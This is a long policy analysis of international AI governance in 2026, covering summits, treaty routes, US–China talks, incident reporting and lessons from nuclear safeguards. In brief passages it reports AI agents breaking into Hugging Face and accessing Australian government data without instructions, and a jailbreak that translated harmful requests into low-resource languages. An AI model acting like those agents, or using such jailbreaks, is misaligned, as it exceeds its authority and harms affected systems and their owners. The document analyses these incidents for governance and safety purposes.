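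At the close, Guterres called on states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its elements: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying these measures. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had said beforehand that the framework was neither a treaty nor regulation, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries could use it to build their own safety systems.

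Guterres asked for a $3 billion AI fund at the Delhi summit in February, according to UN Geneva's *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* notes that the Bridgetown declaration, nine months later, contained no firm financial commitments and named no donors. The newspaper also found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The sum is not small by treaty standards, since the ozone fund took more than two decades to collect that much. But the ozone fund paid countries' costs of obeying a rule they had accepted, while the AI fund has no rule attached. At present, it could therefore improve safety in poorer countries without giving any state a reason to join a treaty.

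### Access, testing and a vote

Computing power is the most tangible thing a treaty's founders could offer. Researchers across Africa have fewer than 1,000 GPUs for training models on local languages, according to GeekWire's *UN digital envoy warns AI influence is concentrated* (2026). Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, adding 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, or 1% of the proposed fund, before buildings and electricity.

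However, shared access can spread the very capability that the rule is supposed to limit. If each H100 achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a pool of 1,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft would normally allow anyone, in

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 29 days. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in less than ten months. Nuclear history gives this worry some support. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it for its first nuclear explosion in 1974. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found more generally that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced threats to their security.

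A shared pool would be easier to supervise than the same chips in private hands, though. Its users and location would be known, and its operator could cap the size of any run. The objection is stronger against handing over the parameters of a frontier model, because the recipient could remove the safeguards and nobody could take the copy back. Access to a model that stays on the developer's computers is safer because the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a user, although some risk of distillation remains.

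Such access would also make poorer countries dependent on a foreign company. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at the summit that her government, too, should be able to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, and that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, allAfrica reports. A right to compensation could help persuade countries like Barbados to join a treaty. It would cost the treaty's founders nothing unless their companies caused damage, and it would not spread any AI capability. The United States might object, since most of the companies liable to pay would be American.

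Any offer has to be better than what a state can get without joining. Open-weight models, including some not far behind the frontier, are free to everyone, and the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization also promises its members better access to AI. If the United States and China competed for supporters by giving out models and chips without conditions, a state could take from both and accept no limits from either. Macron's proposal, made by video at Bridgetown, was closer to a climate club. He argued that access to markets should be conditional on agreement to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

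Help with testing is the offer that best balances value and risk. Global Issues cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 cyber incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Gill says many countries cannot test models built elsewhere. Local testing would benefit rich countries too. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests 79% of the time by translating them into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the UN AI Panel's brief for the Bridgetown summit found that models can still be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Local testers may therefore find faults that developers elsewhere miss. The WAM (2026) report on the summit says a UN-supported network for building AI skills already has 27 centres in five regions, which could host some of this work.

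Many governments care at least as much about who writes the rules. Alicia Todd, who heads ParlAmericas, a network of parliaments in the Americas, said the AI divide was "about influence" over how the technology is developed and governed, not access to it (Jamaica Information Service, *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI*, 2026). Andrew Wheatley, a Jamaican minister, argued at the same conference that one Caribbean position would carry more weight than 15 separate ones. The MIRI draft would give these countries no vote on the limits.

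As a compromise, an AI treaty could adapt Montreal's double majority, letting members change a compute threshold if most states with frontier developers and most states without them agreed. This would give smaller states a real say without letting them outvote the countries that bear most of the cost. But as long as only the United States and China have top frontier developers, a majority of that group would require both, so each would keep a veto.

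## Who would negotiate and adopt the rule

States can vote on a compute threshold only after some of them have negotiated a treaty that contains one. They could negotiate it at the UN, where every member has a seat. The United States and China could instead reach their own agreement and open it to others later, or a coalition of other countries could start without them. Governments took steps along all three routes in 2026.

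| Route | Speed of past examples | Members at the start | Who can block it | Steps in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN treaty open to all | About 17 months for the climate framework convention; 11 years for voluntary norms in cyberspace | Up to 193 | Any state, if negotiators need consensus | Geneva dialogue, Singapore's framework convention, Guterres's request at Bridgetown |
| US–China agreement | Less than two weeks for the final talks on the 1963 nuclear test ban, after nearly five years of failure | 2 | Either government, and 34 US senators if it is a treaty | Dialogue, incident channel, Shenzhen meeting |
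| Coalition of other states | 14 months for the treaty against landmines | Perhaps 20 to 40 | Nobody outside it, but outsiders are not bound | Finnish–Norwegian call, Paris Call |

### A UN treaty open to all

The General Assembly can open treaty talks by a majority vote, so neither the United States nor China could prevent them. Negotiators then usually work by consensus. The chair presents a text, which passes unless a delegation formally objects, even if some delegations dislike it. A single delegation can therefore block the text.

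With 193 members, this is a demanding test. If each had a 99% chance of letting a text pass, and they all decided independently, the chance that nobody objected would be

0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 0.14

In practice, delegations don't decide independently, since few want to object alone. But chairs know that one objection is enough to block consensus, so they tend to remove whatever might provoke one.

States can also adopt a treaty by vote, which requires two thirds of those present and voting unless the conference chooses another rule. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. The vote settled only the wording, and each state still had to decide whether to join. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, Russia did not sign, and China joined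 only in 2020. A majority could adopt an AI treaty over American or Chinese objections in the same way, but neither country would have to obey it unless it joined.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards on 26 September. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him as saying that states must "explore all options", including this one, which is more tentative than the headline. He thought it was too late to halt AI development, but wanted rigorous tests before release, clear limits on autonomous systems and perhaps a new institution to set technical standards. President Erdogan of Turkey also called for a common legal framework.

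The UN's climate convention is the best-known framework convention. The General Assembly opened the talks in December 1990, governments adopted the text in May 1992, and it took effect in March 1994. But it contained no binding limits on emissions. Those came with the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect in February 2005, more than 14 years after the talks began. A framework convention on AI could establish a regular conference and a duty to share information within a few years. However, if talks began in 2027 and followed the climate timetable, the first limits on frontier models would take effect in about 2041.

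The UN's other steps in 2026 were further from a treaty. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, had broader participation than any other forum, but it can't adopt a treaty. According to allAfrica (2026), Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. His request at Bridgetown for talks on a common framework did not start formal negotiations. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to pursue the request.

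UN talks on how states should behave in cyberspace are a discouraging precedent. Government experts first met in 2004 but did not agree on norms until 2015, according to The Indian Express. The 11 voluntary norms include not attacking critical infrastructure and not knowingly letting others use one's territory for cyberattacks. The next group deadlocked in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war. In 2018 the General Assembly created two rival processes, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States, and in 2021 both reaffirmed the same 11 norms. A permanent UN forum has since taken over, but the norms remain voluntary.

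The column concludes that consensus works only when the main adversaries take part, and that a process this slow cannot keep up with AI. The first point is sound, but a UN negotiation on AI may not have to be as slow as the cyber talks. Those talks covered what armies and intelligence agencies may do, which governments are especially reluctant to limit. Talks on a UN treaty against cybercrime, which mostly concerns private criminals, took five years from the December 2019 vote to open them to the adoption of a text. Rules on AI companies would probably fall between the two, because the companies are private but both leading governments regard their models as a source of national power.

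### A decision by the Security Council

If the Security Council finds a threat to international peace, it can bind every UN member without waiting for them to ratify a treaty. A decision needs votes from nine of its 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it.

The Council has used this power to make general rules. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime. In 2004 it required them to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. In a commentary on the Council's 2025 debate on AI, the Stimson Center complained that technology now moves faster than diplomatic consensus can form. The 2001 resolution shows the Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. Its main weakness as a lawmaker for AI is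 that the United States, China and Russia would all have to agree. Other states might also resent a rule written by 15 governments, especially if the permanent members exempted their own military systems.

On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency, convened the meeting and argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it gives more people access to dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and hacking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI." According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, and to set common standards for testing.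 The meeting was a briefing, and the Council imposed no obligations.

### What Washington and Beijing have refused

At the Delhi summit in February, Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He said AI could not bring a better future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reported that he told the Security Council the US supported international dialogue, but that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator." In his view, each country should make its own laws.

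The administration has accordingly voted against the UN AI Panel's members, declined to sign the 2025 Paris declaration and not signed the Finnish–Norwegian call. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration also planned to ask the G20, a group of large economies that the US chairs this year, to create no new institutions for governing AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to safety.

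The G20 leaders are due to meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists AI as one of three main themes, alongside deregulation and energy. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so the summit could not create or forbid a regulator. But Stan points out that governments cite agreed G20 language when they act at home. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wants to use the presidency to pursue a single set of global safety standards.

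China says it wants the UN to lead. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution for AI, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says Beijing does not oppose such oversight. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source models and let each country choose its technology. ABC News reported that he warned against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and against major powers that sought "digital hegemony".

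China has also declined to back some international initiatives. It did not sign the September call, and in 2024 it declined to endorse a non-binding plan for military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, supported in Seoul. It has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization outside the UN, although most UN members already belong to the Global Dialogue. Nobody has tested how much Beijing would accept in a UN treaty, because American opposition makes one unlikely. China can therefore support UN rules with little effect on its own companies. A serious negotiation would soon have to address open-weight models, where safety limits could conflict with the freedom that Fu defended.

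### A US–China agreement that others join

American hostility to global rules has not prevented bilateral talks with China. In May, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Chinese commentators later claimed that Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared China was ahead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). The partnerships cannot explain why the talks began, since both governments had already agreed to hold them.

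At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that calls the technology "super intelligence" and says both countries agreed to use the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it continued to speak of AI. The dispute is trivial, but it shows that two governments can describe the same agreement differently.

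The incident channel is the most concrete result. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid without instructions, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, China would not know whether the United States had ordered the attack. An American official could call to say that the government had not ordered it, name the company and explain how to stop the agents. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche describes a similar case and calls a hotline "a step in the right direction".

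But a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call. The channel would help more if the caller had to supply evidence, such as the agents' activity records, and shut the agents down while the other side watched. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

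Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, a much narrower rule that might not cover a single drone strike. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports both statements. The Chinese account was even vaguer. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, 2026).

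This covers a broader subject than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, though it is no more precise. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". The US therefore seems to object mainly to rules that other countries or a new institution could impose, rather than to all international rules. But nothing the two leaders announced in 2026 would limit what their countries' companies may train. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

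If the two did agree on limits, they could move quickly. Talks on a nuclear test ban had failed for almost five years, partly because the Soviet Union and the West could not agree on inspections to detect underground tests. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union left underground tests out and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and more than 100 other states joined later. France and China refused to join and later tested in the atmosphere, and the superpowers moved their tests underground. An AI agreement could also be fast if it covered incident reports and military command but left out training runs, which are harder to check.

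The US Senate is another obstacle. The Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block a treaty if all 100 vote. In 1999 a treaty to ban all nuclear tests failed with 48 votes. In 2012 a convention on the rights of people with disabilities received 61 votes, five short of the number needed, although it closely resembled existing American law.

Presidents often avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, either on their own authority or with the approval of simple majorities in both houses of Congress. Richard Nixon got that approval from Congress for a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that froze the number of missile launchers. An agreement made by the president alone would be the fastest way to start an incident channel, but the next president could quickly abandon it. It also could not impose new duties on American companies unless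 the president already had the necessary powers or Congress passed a law.

China has no comparable independent legislature, so once signed, the agreement would be more likely to fail in Washington than in Beijing. The American political analyst Kyle Chan, quoted by The Straits Times, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the Miami summit, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

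### A coalition that starts without them

Norway and Finland launched their "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September. The version Finland's president published that day listed leaders or ministers from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The call remained open for others to join.

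The call's signatories want companies to accept mandatory tests, but they ask UN members only to "explore creating an international institution". The institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The signatories do not say whether the institution's standards would be binding, so Garekar overstates the call when he describes it as one for binding international oversight.

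France followed on 9 November with the Paris Call, a declaration that governments and companies signed together. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies the next day. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has a list dated 10 November with nine countries and nine companies. The additions include Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. By 23 November, Macron's count of national leaders had reached 18. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed at the start, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

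The Paris Call goes further than the September call in one respect. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They also promise to disclose known risks and support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks force, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Governments agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incident reports would help. The criticism is justified if one reads the declaration as regulation, but its value as a first step depends on whether the signatories turn these promises into national law or a treaty.

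The September list and the Dutch list of November together cover 24 countries, five of which (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) appear on both. That many would be enough to start a treaty, and the campaign against landmines shows how fast a coalition can work. After talks by consensus produced only weak limits on landmines, Canada invited willing states in October 1996 to ban them outright. Governments adopted a text in September 1997, and 122 signed it that December. The treaty took effect in March 1999.

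The United States, China and Russia never joined the mine ban, and Finland, a leader of the AI call, left it in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia. The treaty still reduced the number of mines, because its members destroyed their own stockpiles. An AI coalition without American or Chinese developers would have few frontier models of its own to restrict. Its members would have to influence foreign companies through access to their markets, as Macron suggested, or through the supply of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Japan. A text that outsiders cannot block is therefore useful mainly as a draft that the United States and China might later sign, or as a condition of sale that their companies would accept rather than lose the market.

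### The five months after Chernobyl

Governments negotiated one of the fastest treaties on a dangerous technology after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not announce the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Experts meeting in Vienna that summer drafted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in four weeks. States adopted it on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later.

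The convention requires a state to notify others immediately of an accident that could spread significant radiation across its borders. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply more information to help other countries protect themselves. It can notify them directly or through the IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency.

Several conditions made this speed possible. The IAEA already existed and had published guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, so the experts had something to build on. Meeting the duty cost little and did not require any country to close a reactor. The drafters made notification voluntary for accidents involving nuclear weapons, which removed a likely objection from the nuclear powers. The convention also needed the consent of only three states to take effect. Duties on the safety of nuclear plants themselves took much longer, and states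 adopted a convention on that subject only in 1994.

The text also lets the state where an accident happens decide whether it is serious enough to report, a weakness that an AI version would share. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied that any of its plants was responsible and never issued a notification.

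By early December 2026, nearly five months after the Hugging Face attack, governments had produced no comparable convention for AI. The American–Chinese channel would cover only two countries, so it would not have helped Australia, whose government health statistics an OpenAI agent had accessed. A convention could require a state to warn any country whose systems an escaped agent had reached, and to report the time and method of the breach and how to stop it. National computer emergency teams could send and receive the warnings, so the United States would not have to accept a new global agency. Defining an incident would be the hard part, but drafters could begin with AI agents that enter foreign computer systems without permission, which are easier to identify than models that are too capable. Warnings about such intrusions seem the most likely subject for a first binding agreement.

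### One agency or several

Any duty beyond notification would need staff to administer it. Lewis Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), divided the possible work among four bodies but did not claim that governments should create all of them.

| Body | Work | Model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the evidence on risks and opportunities | IPCC | Little settled science, and political pressure |
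| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set standards, help states apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance | Civil aviation and nuclear agencies | Fast-changing technology, and states that refuse to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share access to it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Spreading dangerous abilities |
| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers computing power and access to advanced models | CERN, the physics laboratory | Companies' unwillingness to share models, and competition for researchers |

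The UN AI Panel already does much of the first job. The other three are still mostly undone, although the Bridgetown proposals for shared computing power resemble the third.

One agency could do several of these jobs, but some of them conflict. Staff who had to spread access to advanced AI would be reluctant to declare it too dangerous, and states might punish the scientific assessors for an unwelcome decision by the inspectors. Standards and monitoring belong together because a limit is useful only if inspectors can measure it. The ozone treaty offers a workable model, in which one set of member states makes the decisions, separate expert panels assess the science, and a separate committee runs the fund.

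Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared central and fragmented systems in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. A central body has more political weight and avoids duplicated work. It also makes participation easier for poor countries, which cannot send experts to a dozen forums. But it is slow to set up and hard to adapt as the technology changes, and it may have to weaken its rules to attract members. With several bodies, states can pick whichever is most favourable to them, a practice known as forum shopping.

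They concluded that design matters more than the number of bodies, and that a badly designed central agency could be worse than fragmentation because states would be stuck with it. They advised waiting to see whether existing bodies learned to work together before creating a central agency. Six years later, the evidence is not encouraging. The United States prefers bilateral talks, China has founded its own organisation, and the Europeans have gathered signatures for two separate calls, so each can avoid the forum where the others' objections would be hardest to ignore.

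This fragmentation makes a central body more useful but also less likely. A small agency with one narrow task, such as keeping a common register of incidents, would avoid most of the dangers that Cihon and colleagues describe, and states could easily close it if it failed. The institution in the Finnish–Norwegian call would be harder to build, because it could convene states over a dangerous model only if someone with access reported that the model had crossed the threshold.

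## Inspection: what nuclear safeguards do and how far they carry over

An institution that sets limits on AI needs a way to check what developers and governments tell it. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution proposed in the Finnish–Norwegian call to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to A News. The IAEA has checked for more than half a century that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Its system of accounting and inspection, called safeguards, is the obvious model for an AI treaty, but parts of that system are useless for chips because of how they differ from plutonium.

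Most of the agency's work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty lets the five states that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep them while they negotiate on disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

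An AI treaty would have to begin with the United States and China, which have little experience of compulsory nuclear inspection. Each has a voluntary agreement, under which the state lists eligible facilities and the IAEA chooses some of them to inspect.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

Before an inspection, the state sends the IAEA the design of each nuclear plant and reports how much nuclear material it holds, receives and ships. Inspectors then visit to check that the plant and its material match these records. They count containers, weigh a random sample of them, measure the radiation they give off and send small amounts of the material to laboratories near Vienna. They seal containers they have measured so that they don't have to measure them again, and install cameras to record what happens between visits.

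They then balance the books for a fixed period, much as an auditor would:

opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose that a plant began with 100 kg of plutonium, received 20 kg, shipped 15 kg and has 104.5 kg at the end. The balance is

100 + 20 − 15 − 104.5 = 0.5 kg

The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a weapon, although the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg. A gap of 0.5 kg is far below either figure and may only reflect measurement error. If the combined error of the measurements has a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, a shortfall at least this large will appear by chance about one time in six. But a thief who took 0.5 kg in every period would have 8 kg after 16 periods, so inspectors also add up the gaps over time.

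Accounting works less well in a large plant. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel and measures it with an error of 1%, the standard deviation is 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the loss must be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kg, which is enough for 33 weapons. In 2003 Japan admitted that its books for one such plant, at Tokai, were 206 kg short after 25 years. Officials later explained all but 59 kg, mostly as plutonium that had gone into waste or decayed. Inspectors in such plants therefore also have to rely heavily on cameras and seals.

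When the figures do not add up, inspectors ask the operator for an explanation and measure again. If the state can't resolve the problem, the agency's director general takes it to the 35-state Board of Governors. If the board finds the state in non-compliance, it "shall report" this to the Security Council under Article XII.C of the agency's statute. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that the board still decides when a violation is serious enough to report, and how long to wait. Before 2026, the board had reported Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

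Nuclear safeguards cost surprisingly little. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, a few hundred of them inspectors, and spends roughly €160 million of its regular budget on safeguards each year. At the chip price in the MIRI draft, that would buy about 6,000 H100s, well under half the 16,000 in the Llama 3.1 example. The IAEA reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by mid-2025. In 2024 it made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, an average of little more than two per site.

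The agency aims for "credible assurances" rather than absolute ones, and hopes that the risk of early detection will deter states from cheating. There is some evidence that it does. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Safeguards are only part of the reason, because American security guarantees and the high cost of a weapons programme also helped.

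### What inspectors missed in Iraq and North Korea

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and for years inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings on a site that earlier inspectors had often visited. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. The earlier inspectors had checked the declared material correctly but had not been asked to look for anything else.

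The IAEA was already legally responsible for checking all nuclear material in a state, declared or not, but in practice it had concentrated on declared sites. In 1993 it began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led to the 1997 Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. A state that accepts it must report on uranium mines, fuel research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit places with no declared material, often at only 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect particles that reveal past nuclear work.

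But the protocol is voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and Brazil has not signed. An AI treaty that made searches for hidden data centres optional would have the same gap, and the states that refused would probably include some that most needed searching.

In North Korea, inspectors did detect the deception. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The agency's analysis of samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, and had therefore probably made more than it admitted. North Korea refused access to two suspected waste sites, and the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme the following year but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from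 the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice, so a state can acquire nuclear technology as a member and use it after leaving. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by requiring a departing state to give up its large groups of chips, but someone would still have to enforce that requirement.

### Inspection in Iran

The Iranian case shows how much inspectors depend on the state they inspect. The agency had been investigating uranium traces at undeclared Iranian sites since 2018. On 12 June 2025 its board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained the traces. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined the bombing.

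Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025, but a second war began in February 2026. In June, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that a preliminary US-Iran deal required access for inspectors. Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

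The board put off its report to the Security Council three times before approving it on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it. Both can veto any action by the council, so The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* described concrete measures as unlikely.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect the loss of one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter (IAEA 2025). By early December 2026, it had been unable to check the material at Iran's bombed sites for nearly 18 months. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, containing up to about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for a weapon, so the stock would be enough for ten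 if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much of the stock is left, though the agency believes that more than 200 kg of it remains at one site.

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). On 13 November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied at the end of the month that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

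Safeguards produced useful evidence in Iran, including the unexplained traces and a precise figure for the stock before the war, but they could not preserve inspectors' access once the country was under attack. Military action against a suspected AI programme might likewise destroy some chips but end the inspections that had located the rest.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments first tried to put nuclear technology under international control when only the United States had the bomb. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to a UN commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material, and would license and inspect the rest. Permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the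 controls were working.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Baruch adapted, had argued that inspectors alone could not control national plants because a government could always seize them, so it favored international ownership. The NPT later left the plants in national hands despite this warning.

The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and agree on controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto or accept foreign managers and inspectors with such wide powers. Each side had good reason to reject the other's timetable. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet timetable would have required the United States to destroy its weapons without knowing whether anyone was secretly building more. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by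 ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

A fairer timetable might not have saved the plan, since in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb and probably would not have stopped. But the timing problem is relevant to AI, because if American developers are ahead when talks begin, China will not want to freeze its own work and admit inspectors before the United States has given anything up. The two countries could move in small matching steps. For example, each could declare some of its data centres before either accepts a limit.

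### Inspectors for chemicals but not for germs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has an agency with about 500 staff. Its inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, finishing in 2023. They also visit commercial plants. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, only a handful of officials who support its meetings.

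Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical weapons, mainly for physical reasons. An army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon and has to make it from other chemicals, which the treaty can list and factories can report. Keeping accounts of germs is pointless because they multiply, so a state can destroy its stock before an inspection and grow a new one from a vial afterwards. The equipment is also much the same as a vaccine maker's.

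Industry mattered too. American chemical companies helped negotiators design inspections that the companies could accept. These included "managed access", which lets a company cover sensitive equipment if it satisfies the inspectors another way. Drug companies were much more worried about their secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the biological weapons treaty, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats while exposing biodefence work and commercial secrets.

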